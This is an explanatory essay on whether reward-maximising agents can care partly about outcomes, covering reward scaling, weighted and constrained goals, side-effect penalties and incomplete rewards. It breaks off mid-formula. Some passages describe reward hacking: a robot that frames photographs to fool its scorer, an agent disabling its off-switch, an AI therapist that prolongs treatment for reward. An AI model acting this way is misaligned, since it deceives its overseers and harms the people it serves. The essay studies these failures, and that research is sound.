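# Can a reward-maximising agent care about an outcome only partly?

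## What it could mean for a reward maximiser to care partly

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a program or a person scores what it did, and the training process adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers use the method on robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots. Because training pushes towards a higher score, people often call the resulting agent a reward maximiser, and they tend to picture it caring without limit about whatever it cares about at all. Whether that picture is right affects several practical questions, including whether a slight concern for people could survive in an agent with a much larger goal, and whether designers could build an agent with modest wants.

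Much of the disagreement comes from the word "partly", which has several meanings. One of them, caring weakly about everything, is meaningless for an agent that maximises exactly. A few definitions and a small example show why.

### A delivery robot

A robot starts each shift at the loading dock of a hospital with one letter and one parcel. Its designers have set the rewards, the numbers that training assigns to its actions, at 1 for dropping the letter in a tray, 10 for handing over the parcel at a desk, and 0 for anything else. The tray is one step from the dock. The desk is two steps from the dock by the direct corridor and three by way of the tray. The shift ends when the robot hands over the parcel, so a robot that goes straight to the desk never delivers the letter.

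Each shift is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with a discount on later ones:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward on the first step, $r_1$ the reward on the second, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent considers only the immediate reward, and the closer the factor is to 1, the more later rewards count, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the route by the tray has a return of 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1, and the direct route has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9.0. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the returns are 7.4 and 8.0, so the direct route is now better, although the rewards for the letter and the parcel are unchanged. For this reason, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats the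 discount factor as part of the objective. Language models are a simpler case because developers who train them on human preferences usually give one reward for a whole response and set the factor to 1, according to Lambert (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation, so "always go by the tray" is a policy and so is "go by the tray nine times in ten". Chance can enter through the policy or through the building (a lift may stick), so we compare policies by their expected return, which is the average return across all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A reward maximiser is an agent whose policy has the highest expected return available. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward maximiser is the robot that always goes by the tray.

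A utility function resembles a reward function, but it describes what the agent itself prefers rather than what the people who run the training choose to reward. It assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. For an idealised agent that ranks its options by expected return, the return is the utility function. Whether any trained agent is like that is a separate question.

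### Why small rewards do not make a weak desire

Suppose the designers want a robot that cares only a little about its deliveries, so they divide every reward by a thousand. The letter now earns 0.001 and the parcel 0.01. Going by the tray now returns 0.0091 and going directly returns 0.0090, so the robot still goes by the tray every time.

In general, let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$. If every reward is multiplied by a positive constant $c$, the constant factors out of the sum, and each policy's expected return becomes $c \cdot J(\pi)$. A policy with the highest $J$ therefore also has the highest $c \cdot J$. This means an exact maximiser will go to the same lengths for outcomes worth 0.001 and 0.01 as for outcomes worth 1 and 10. Its behaviour stays the same however small $c$ gets, unless $c$ reaches zero, where all policies tie and the rewards give no reason to choose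 one over another.

The relative size of the rewards does make a difference. Suppose the robot can either deliver the letter for a certain reward of 1 or try to deliver the parcel for a reward of 10 and perhaps fail, with no discounting. It should try for the parcel whenever the chance of success is above 1 in 10, since 10 × 0.1 = 1. Dividing both rewards by a thousand doesn't change this threshold, but raising the letter's reward to 5 moves it to 1 in 2. The ratio between the rewards is thus an exchange rate that sets how likely the parcel delivery must be to succeed before the robot will give up the certain letter.

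The table gives the returns of the two routes, with $\gamma = 0.9$ throughout.

| Rewards | By the tray | Direct | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter 1, parcel 10 | 9.1 | 9.0 | By the tray |
| Letter 0.001, parcel 0.01 | 0.0091 | 0.0090 | By the tray |
| Letter 1, parcel 20 | 17.2 | 18.0 | Direct |
| Letter 1, parcel 10, and a charge of 1 for every step | 6.39 | 7.1 | Direct |

The last row shows why the word "ratio" needs care, since adding the same amount to the reward of every step is different from multiplying every reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the two separately, as a constant shift and as positive linear scaling. In a task that never ends, a constant shift adds the same sum to the return of every policy, so it doesn't change their ranking. But the robot's working shifts differ in length, so subtracting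 a fixed amount at each step penalises time and favours the shorter route.

Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, is a subtler way to change the rewards without changing the agent's preferences. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state $s$ and adds $\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. If $\Phi$ is 5 at the tray and 0 everywhere else, the step to the tray now earns 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the step away from it loses 5, or 4.5 after discounting. The return by the tray is 5.5 − 4.5 + 8.1 = 9.1, the same as before. Anyone who looked only at the first step would wrongly conclude that the letter had become more than half as important as the parcel. How much an outcome counts depends on the returns of whole courses of action, and the reward on one step can be a poor guide to it.

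In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward function leave which kinds of behaviour untouched. If an agent ranks gambles over whole courses of events by expected return, the only changes that preserve its preferences are multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, applying potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and altering rewards for moves that the agent can never make. The first two correspond to a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, by which preferences between gambles determine a utility function except for its unit and zero point. Whether an agent's utilities are "small" therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, as it does for a temperature of 20 degrees.

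The result concerns preferences over every conceivable gamble, and an agent's behaviour in one environment reveals far less about them. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the robot goes by the tray for any parcel reward between 0 and about 11.1, so a person who watched it for a year could not tell whether a parcel counted ten times as much as a letter or half as much. The ratio between rewards can decide a choice, but many choices are not close enough for it to do so.

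All this holds for exact maximisers. Skalse and colleagues also treat Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose better actions more often than worse ones, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference in return. The scale of the rewards does affect how these agents behave. If the robot chooses this way with a sensitivity of 10, the original rewards give a gap of 0.1 between the routes, and it goes by the tray about 73 per cent of the time. With the rewards divided by a thousand, it does so about half the time. Reward scale also matters when training includes a KL penalty, which penalises moving away from a starting model's behaviour and is common in training language models. A uniformly weak desire is therefore possible, but only in an agent whose choices depend on something besides reward, such as noise or a pull towards old habits.

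### Earning reward and wanting it

So far, "reward maximiser" has described how well a policy scores, but a high score doesn't establish what the agent wants. Suppose the hospital's engineer gives the parcel reward by pressing a button after each delivery. If deliveries and button presses always coincide in training, a robot that wants parcels delivered and a robot that wants the button pressed will behave identically and earn the same return. Their behaviour will differ only once a robot can get a delivery without a button press, or a button press without a delivery.

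Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably picks reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. He argues that reinforcement learning does not in general produce such agents, but limits this claim to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly towards actions that scored well.

Turner's main argument is that when a reward arrives, the training process strengthens the computations that led to it. In the robot, these computations dealt with corridors, desks and parcels but not the button, so there is no thinking about the button to strengthen. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests something pleasant that any agent would naturally desire. He also concludes that, since a reward is a tool for shaping an agent, it should not be read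 as a statement of how good an outcome is, and that a reward function is not a kind of utility function.

Turner disputes the obvious reply that training keeps the policies that score highest, and so must end up with policies that aim at the score. By the same reasoning, people should aim to maximise copies of their genes, because evolution selected for genetic fitness. Very few people do, and most want things like food, friends and children. Selection for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns its 10 exactly when the parcel reaches the desk, training favours delivering the parcel as much as getting the reward. Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the highest return, but they assume a learner that explores everything, and a real robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

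He also argues that if a capable robot already cares about parcels and understands its own training, pressing the button is a bad plan by its current goals. The robot can foresee that pressing the button would train it to do so again, after which fewer parcels would reach the desk.

The strongest objection came from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in the comments below the essay. He pointed out that in practice, reward and task completion will sometimes differ during training unless someone takes extraordinary care to prevent it. Whenever they differ, a policy of choosing whatever will probably be rewarded earns more reward than a policy of trying to complete the task, provided the agent understands its situation well enough to tell the difference. Training that selects for reward should then move agents towards the first policy. In the same thread, Lukas Finnveden gave the example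 of an AI trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out which action the human will rate highest. In the hospital, the engineer might judge deliveries from a photograph of the desk. On days when the desk is locked, a robot that aims at good photographs still collects its 10 by leaving the parcel outside the door and framing the photograph carefully, while a robot that aims at deliveries does not collect the 10.

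Steven Byrnes, who defended a weaker version of Turner's position, answered that the order of events matters. In the first successful episodes, the agent completes the task and receives reward together, so it may come to want the task, the reward, or both to different extents. An agent that comes to want the task early and later understands its own training might avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Small differences in reward also need not determine which policy the agent learns, since other features of the training algorithm can favour a policy that scores slightly lower.

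Christiano's objection seems right where scoring errors are common and the agent can predict them, as in much training on human judgement. Such errors teach an agent to aim at whatever the scorer will approve, but they do not by themselves teach it to seize the button if the button was never within reach. A participant in the discussion of Turner's later essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, similarly distinguishes wanting the literal reward signal from wanting to do what an untampered reward function would score highly. Turner now considers direct reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward may already be there for training to strengthen. He still predicts that reward-seeking will not arise spontaneously.

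On neither side's view can we infer the strength of an agent's desires from its reward function. The designers wrote down 1 and 10, but a trained robot may care about letters and parcels in a different proportion, or about something that merely accompanied them. Turner even expects generally intelligent agents to care partly about reward itself. He thinks they will have "secondary, relatively weaker values around reward", much as many people care somewhat about pleasure and a great deal about other things.

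### Six readings of "partly"

To say that an agent cares only partly about an outcome can mean any of the following.

- It gives the outcome a small weight, as the robot does if a letter counts for a tenth of a parcel.
- Its objective leaves out something that matters, such as the potted plants in the corridor, for which the robot's designers wrote no reward.
- The outcome pulls only mildly on its behaviour, so that training makes the robot somewhat more likely to deliver parcels than it was before.
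- It has no preference between some outcomes, and would not, for example, give up anything to make its shift longer or shorter.
- Its wish is soon satisfied: the first parcel of the day matters a great deal to the robot and the fiftieth hardly at all.
- It cares in some contexts only, and a robot that works hard for parcels in the hospital where it trained ignores them in a warehouse.

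## An agent with one large goal and one small goal

The easiest way to represent partial concern for a goal is to give it a small weight. Suppose an agent has 100 units of some resource to divide between two goals. It multiplies the value of the large goal by 0.99 and the value of the small goal by 0.01, then adds the results. These weights alone do not determine how the agent divides the resource. One kind of agent gives the small goal exactly 1 unit, while others give it an amount that differs from 1 unit by a factor of a hundred or more.

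### Dividing a hundred units

Let $x$ be the number of units that go to the large goal and $y = 100 - x$ the number that go to the small one. The agent picks the split with the highest value of

$$U = 0.99\,u(x) + 0.01\,u(y)$$

where $u$ turns units into value. If every unit is worth as much as the last, then $u(x) = x$. Moving a unit from the large goal to the small one loses 0.99 and gains 0.01, however many units have moved already, so the small goal gets nothing.

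The result changes if each further unit adds less value than the one before. With a logarithm, $u(x) = \ln x$, an extra unit adds roughly $1/x$ when a goal already has $x$ units. If the large goal gets $x$ units and the small goal gets $y$, the agent divides them so that an extra unit would add the same weighted value to either goal. This happens when $0.99/x = 0.01/y$, which gives the small goal 1 unit. With square roots, the condition is $0.99/(2\sqrt{x}) = 0.01/(2\sqrt{y})$, so $\sqrt{y}$ is 1/99 of $\sqrt{x}$. That makes $y$ 1/9,801 of $x$, and the small goal gets about 0.01 units.

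| Value of $x$ units | Worth of an extra unit | Small goal gets |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | constant | 0 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | falls as $1/\sqrt{x}$ | 0.01 |
| $\ln x$ | falls as $1/x$ | 1 |
| $-1/x$ | falls as $1/x^2$ | 9.1 |

The weights are the same in every row. For the square-root agent to give 1 unit to the small goal, its designers would have to raise that goal's weight from 0.01 to about 0.09.

The small goal always gets something in the last three rows because the first tiny amount it receives is worth an enormous amount per unit. With $\ln(1 + x)$, which is nearly the same as $\ln x$ for large amounts, that value per unit is finite. The small goal gets nothing until the agent has more than 98 units to divide, and it gets only 0.02 when the agent has 100. The large goal's curve matters just as much, since if 90 units satisfied the large goal completely, the other ten would go to the small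 one.

All this assumes that the goals compete for the same units. Suppose the agent also has five units that are useless for the large goal. Even the agent with constant returns will spend all five on the small goal, because it gains 0.05 by doing so. It would do the same if the weight were one in a million, but with a weight of zero it would have no reason to. So even a tiny weight decides any choice that makes no difference to the large goal. Where the goals conflict, the agent with constant returns gives up a unit of the large goal only for more than 99 units of the small one.

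The same thing happens in language model training. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes a reward for search agents, which are models that look up documents before they answer a question. The reward is an answer score plus 0.25 times a retrieval score, which measures progress in finding the right documents. Both scores run from 0 to 1. Training compares several attempts at the same question, and when all of them have the same answer score, the retrieval score alone determines which attempts training reinforces.

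### A penalty is a price

Suppose a vase blocks a robot's shortcut, and the designers subtract 20 from the robot's reward if it breaks the vase. They may have meant "do not break the vase", but a reward maximiser will break it whenever the shortcut adds more than 20 to its reward.

What the shortcut is worth depends on how much the robot discounts the future. If it brings in 1 extra per step for ever, its total value is

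$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 100 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 5 at a discount factor of 0.8. The penalty of 20 therefore protects the vase at 0.8 and fails to protect it at 0.99, with the break-even point at 0.95. An engineer who raised the factor to make the robot plan further ahead would have made the vase affordable without touching the penalty.

The problem in this example is that the robot is penalised once for breaking the vase but gains from the shortcut forever. If it instead lost 2 for every step on which the vase lay broken, the total penalty would be 200 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 10 at 0.8, twice the value of the shortcut in both cases. But the designers would still need to know roughly what the shortcut was worth, and they would need to set a penalty for everything else the robot might damage. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*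 (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) repeats a remark by Michael Littman and others that it is hard to put a sensible dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

### Charging for side effects in general

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) tested a way to avoid setting a separate penalty for each thing an agent might damage. They observed that most damage gets in the way of many different goals. Spilt paint, for example, is a nuisance for anyone who needs the floor clean, for whatever reason. They therefore penalised the agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of randomly generated goals.

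For each random reward function $R_i$, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the best return the agent could get under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task and $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty. The denominator is there because the scale of the random rewards is arbitrary. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would let that pass.

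The researchers tested this in five small grid worlds, each with a task worth 1 and a tempting side effect. The agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, or block a moving pallet. The side effect carried a penalty of 2, but the agent never observed this penalty. With $\lambda = 0.67$ and 30 random goals, an agent that planned nine steps ahead got the best possible outcome in all five worlds. An earlier method, relative reachability, which penalises making situations unreachable, did so in three, and an ordinary learner with no added penalty did so in two. As few as five random goals were enough. But the successful planner had a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned without one failed the off-switch test.

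The weight $\lambda$ still determined whether the agent finished the task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue none of the random goals, so it lost the whole of $\lambda$ and was left with a net reward of $1 - \lambda$. When $\lambda$ was 0.67, the net reward was 0.33, and the agent finished. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the net reward was negative, and the agent never ended an episode by reaching the goal. At low values of $\lambda$, it began pushing the crate into the corner again. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

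These worlds had dozens of states and one side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. Its developers thought that penalties of this kind needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested such a penalty in SafeLife, using a single auxiliary goal that a neural network had derived from random play. On a task where new cells kept appearing at random, their agent earned 111 per cent of the reward of an agent trained without the penalty and caused 39 per cent as many side effects. On another task it caused three quarters as many side effects, and on a third it caused 63 per cent as many but earned less reward. All these results came from the levels on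 which the agents had trained. Raising the penalty's weight made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving. Turner later included the original method in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

### What no weights can select

Some preferences do not correspond to any choice of weights. Suppose the delivery robot has one morning to serve two wards and can follow one of three plans, which deliver (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) items to the wards. If a delivery to the first ward has weight $w$ and a delivery to the second has weight $1 - w$, the plans score $10w$, 4 and $10(1 - w)$. Either $w$ or $1 - w$ is at least a half, so one of the lopsided plans always scores at least 5, and no choice of weights makes the robot pick (4, 4). If the robot instead scores each plan by the smaller of its two numbers, the scores are 0, 4 and 0,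 and it picks the balanced plan.

Weighted sums can select some balanced plans. If the middle plan had delivered (6, 6), any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6 would have selected it. The plan (4, 4) loses because it falls below the straight line between the two extremes. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) state the general rule in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours a solution in a concave part of the trade-off curve. Diminishing returns can lead an agent to choose such a solution, just as they kept the small goal from being ignored in the division of 100 units. If the robot takes the square root of each ward's deliveries before weighting them equally, the extreme plans score about 1.58 and the balanced one scores 2.

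A robot that tosses a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10) delivers 5 items to each ward on average, more than the 4 each ward gets from (4, 4). Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the smaller-of-the-two rule applies to the averages or to each morning's deliveries. If it applies to the averages, which might be good enough for letters but not for medicine, the coin toss scores 5 and wins. If it applies to each morning's deliveries, the coin toss scores 0 every time, because one ward always goes without, and (4, 4) is still best.

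A robot that maximises a weighted sum has no particular reason to toss the coin. With equal weights, the coin toss scores 5, and so does serving the first ward every morning for a year.

### Limits and strict priorities

Designers can also ask the robot to deliver as much as possible to the first ward, provided that the second ward gets at least 4 items on average. If the robot must choose one plan and keep to it, it will choose (4, 4). If it may randomise, it does better by serving the first ward on 60 per cent of mornings and the second on 40 per cent, for an average of (6, 4).

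No weighting of the two wards produces this behaviour. Suppose a delivery to the first ward earns 1 and a delivery to the second earns $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the robot always serves the first ward, and when it is above 1, the robot always serves the second. At exactly 1, every mixture of the two earns the same, so the robot has no reason to keep to 60 and 40. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári explains that a standard problem with a single reward always has a best policy that does not randomise, whereas a problem with a limit may have no such policy. Replacing the limit with a term in the reward, even one with the ideal weight, can therefore give a policy that breaks the limit.

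The remedy he describes is to keep changing the penalty weight while the agent learns, raising it when the agent breaks the limit and lowering it otherwise. The weight has to adjust faster than the policy. When the policy adjusted faster in his simulation, it kept swinging from one extreme to the other. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a similar rule to a penalty modelled on the 2019 one, adjusting its weight while the agent is in use, so that operators choose an acceptable rate of harm instead of a weight.

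A limit expresses a different kind of partial concern from a small weight. The robot will do a great deal to raise the second ward's average to 4, but it gains nothing from a fifth item. An absolute limit can also be too strict. If every trip carries a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a vase, a rule that allows no risk of breakage forbids all trips, while a penalty of 20 lowers the expected reward of each trip by only 0.00002.

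An agent with strict, or lexicographic, priorities compares options on the first goal and uses the second only to break ties. In the division of 100 units, it behaves just like the weighted agent with constant returns. Both give the small goal none of the shared units and all five of the units that the large goal cannot use. But the weighted agent would give up one unit of the large goal for 200 units of the small one, while the agent with strict priorities would refuse such a trade whatever the rate.

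Vamplew and colleagues point out that a single value cannot represent a strict priority of one goal over another. However small the lesser goal's weight, enough of that goal will outweigh a slight loss of the greater one. Weights can imitate a strict priority only when the lesser goal is bounded and the greater one changes in large steps. The bonus in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* partly achieves this because it never exceeds 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. But answers can earn partial marks, and one that scores 0.4 with perfect retrieval (0.65 in total) beats one that scores 0.6 with no bonus.

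### Is one number enough?

The argument over weights is part of a larger one about reinforcement learning. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of a single numerical reward. They recognised that agents have many concerns, but argued that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They also thought that researchers should prefer the general problem to special cases such as multi-objective learning, because a solution to the general problem would also cover the special cases.

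Vamplew and colleagues reversed that last argument. They wrote that a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so the method that handles lists is more general. They added that animals have no single drive. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours, and it values food more when it is hungry, so the relative importance of its drives keeps changing. This last point seems weaker than the others, because a reward function can take hunger into account and still return one number.

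The two-ward example is also less damaging to Silver's side than it first looks. At the end of the morning, the designers could give the robot a reward equal to the smaller of its two delivery counts. This reward is a single number, and a robot maximising it would choose (4, 4). The robot and its reward function would only need to keep a tally of what each ward has received.

The need for a tally matters because most of the theory assumes a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. Abel and colleagues proved that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. Suppose a robot should use one door on the way out and the other on the way back, in either order. A Markov reward that gives both orders the highest return must make the two doors equally good on each leg, so using the same door twice earns just as much. If the state also records which door the robot used first, a Markov reward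 can express the task.

Memory does not help with limits on averages. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. The preferences must satisfy the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and a fifth condition about time. Under the fifth, putting the same step before two courses of events multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. Independence, one of the first four, requires an agent that prefers A to B to also prefer an even chance of A or C to an even chance of B or C.

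Limits on averages can violate independence. Suppose the robot may break at most half a vase a day on average. Plan A makes 1 delivery and breaks nothing, plan B makes 10 deliveries and breaks one vase, and plan C is to stay at the dock. The robot prefers A to B, because B exceeds the limit. But if each plan is mixed with C by a coin toss, the robot prefers the mixture with B, which averages 5 deliveries and stays within the limit at half a vase, to the mixture with A, which averages half a delivery. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this form, and note that rewards with several dimensions can express more than a single reward only by giving up at least one of the conditions. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) reach a compatible result in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*. They show that no reward function that stays fixed over time can express a class of problems that includes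 these limits.

The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than their titles suggest. A single reward is enough for anyone who accepts the conditions and lets the reward depend on enough of the past, but not for someone who wants a strict priority or a limit on an average. Whether it is reasonable to want those things is a question about values.

The practical arguments for keeping goals separate seem stronger. An agent that has learned about safety and speed separately can change its behaviour almost at once when people decide that safety should count for more, whereas an agent that has only seen their sum has no basis for adapting. Vamplew and colleagues add that people can ask an agent with separate goals which trade-off it made and what it would have done under another, and that the agent can defer to them when it is unsure which trade-off they would want. It still has to combine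 its goals to act, and Vamplew and colleagues give it a utility function or something similar to do this. The advantage is that people can inspect and revise how the goals are combined.

Silver and Sutton have since moved some way in this direction. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), their 2025 essay describes agents whose reward function adds and drops measures as the user's goals change. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that they do not explain which signal should dominate when two conflict. The search agents' developers settled that question by applying several possible weights to 3,840 saved attempts from short training runs and checking how often the retrieval bonus would reverse the ranking of two answers. They chose a weight of 0.25.

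## A reward that leaves out part of what matters

An agent has no reason to serve a goal that its reward leaves out, but it would have one if the reward gave that goal even a tiny weight. Designers usually leave a goal out because they didn't think of it or have no way to measure it. Even if the reward includes three of the four things that matter, the agent may still fall well short of delivering most of the value.

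### Three goods out of four

Suppose people care equally about four goods, and an agent has 100 units to divide among them. The best division is 25 units each. The reward includes only the first three goods, so the agent gives each of them 33.3 units and the fourth nothing.

How much people lose depends on their true utility. If it is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, the agent's division lowers it from 20 to 17.3. If it is the sum of their logarithms, the best division gives 12.9 and the agent's division gives no finite value, because $\ln x$ falls without limit as $x$ approaches zero. Utility is 5.9 when a hundredth of a unit of the fourth good remains, and −3.3 when a millionth remains.

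Now suppose the reward gives the fourth good a weight of 0.01 and each of the others a weight of 1. An agent with a logarithmic reward then allocates about 0.33 units to the fourth good, a hundredth of what it allocates to each of the others, and true utility is 9.4.

Utility scores have no natural zero, so percentages of them mean little. The table instead gives the number of units that, divided evenly among the four goods, would be as good for people as what the agent does. The numbers are for a reward that uses the same curve as true utility.

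| True value of $x$ units | Fourth good left out | Fourth good at weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 100 | 100 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 75 | 75.5 |
| $\ln x$ | 0 | 42 |

In the top row the goods are perfect substitutes, so people lose nothing when one of them disappears. With square roots, leaving out a quarter of the values does as much harm as losing a quarter of the resources, and the small weight hardly helps. With logarithms, the small weight leaves 42 instead of 0, and a weight a hundred times smaller would still leave 13. Leaving a value out is therefore different from giving it a small weight when people need some minimum of the good, as with food or air. This is why the distinction matters in arguments about whether a powerful AI would cause human extinction.

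The small weight on the fourth good protects people only if the reward has diminishing returns. If the designers write a reward that just adds up quantities, the agent will devote no resources to that good even at a weight of 0.99, however badly people need it.

### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete reward must end in losses of the logarithmic kind. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, but the reward depends on only $J$ of them, where $J < L$. More of any attribute is better, but a shared constraint limits them all, so at the limit of what is feasible, more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. They assume almost nothing about the robot except that it keeps raising its reward towards the highest feasible level.

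If the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its lowest possible value, since otherwise the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to earn more reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to disaster if two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one missing attribute must have a low enough minimum. Optimisation then eventually pushes true utility below any given level, whatever the starting point and however well the designers chose the attributes in the reward.

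They explain the result with a quantity called sensitivity, which is the utility people gain from an attribute per unit of the constraint it uses. With logarithms, the sensitivity of a good is $1/x$. At the even division, it is 0.04 for all four goods. When the fourth good is down to 0.01 units, its sensitivity is 100, while that of the others is 0.03. The robot still takes from the fourth good to add to the others, because the loss does not affect its reward. With square roots, the loss is limited because a good's contribution to utility cannot fall below zero.

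Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends posts to users. People care about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The model represents users' limited attention by requiring the squares of the four numbers to add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because these are easier to measure. If the attributes start at 2, 2, 6.8 and 6.8, the total is 17.6. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total climbs to 20, when all four stand at 5. It then drops to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two reach zero. This shows why a flawed reward can look successful for a while. The loss is limited because this is the square-root case in different symbols.

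### A small reward for the means

A reward function can include everything that matters and still fail because it also gives a little reward for something that is only a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows this in a world with three states. In the waiting state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds at each step with a small probability $\epsilon$. Leaving takes it to the means, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the end, where the reward is a large number $M$. After reaching the end, it goes back to waiting.

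With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a full round lasts 102 steps on average, and the agent spends 100 of them waiting. It earns 99 per round, or 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the means forever earns −1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

Now suppose the designers set the reward at the means to 5 instead of −1. A full round earns 105, or 1.03 per step, but staying at the means earns 5 per step. The reward maximiser stays there forever, although the reward for reaching the end is still twenty times as large.

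Marklund and colleagues describe such errors as a mixture of reward and value. The value of a state is the total future reward an agent can expect from it, measured relative to the average. The means has a low reward but a high value, because the end is one step away. With the numbers above, its value exceeds that of the waiting state by about 97, and the value of the end exceeds it by about 99. A mixture of 98 per cent reward and 2 per cent value falls just short of trapping the agent, but one with 3 per cent value traps it. They prove that any fixed share of value, however small, will trap the agent once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

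It is so sensitive because the environment prevents the agent from returning to the end often but lets it stay as long as it likes in a state with high value and a reward well below average. A small weight on the fourth good limited the damage, but a small weight on the means causes damage here because rewards at separate steps add up, so the thousandth step at the means adds as much reward as the first. The vase in the earlier example broke for the same reason.

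Rewards learned from people are prone to this error. Someone who compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour will often prefer the clip that ends in a promising position, so a reward fitted to such choices will be high in promising positions. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on a learned reward in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and it climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that gets reward whenever a patient with obsessive compulsive disorder resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the therapist gets the most reward by repeating one-minute exercises. Their proof covers only the three-state world, and they expect real learned rewards to be messier than an exact mixture.

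Potential shaping is one way to reward progress without this trap, since an agent gains nothing from it by standing still. For learned rewards, Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose fitting two functions to people's choices, a reward for what happens during a clip and a value for the position in which it ends. If someone wrongly believes that a corridor leads to treasure, the mistake then affects the estimated value of the corridor but not the estimated reward.

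### Pushing harder on a flawed reward

Experiments on language models give some idea of what happens before optimisation reaches the end point that the theorems describe. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a second reward model, the proxy, to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the proxy. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's behaviour had moved from where it started. Beyond some point the gold score fell, although the proxy score kept rising.

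Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. Their law is

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

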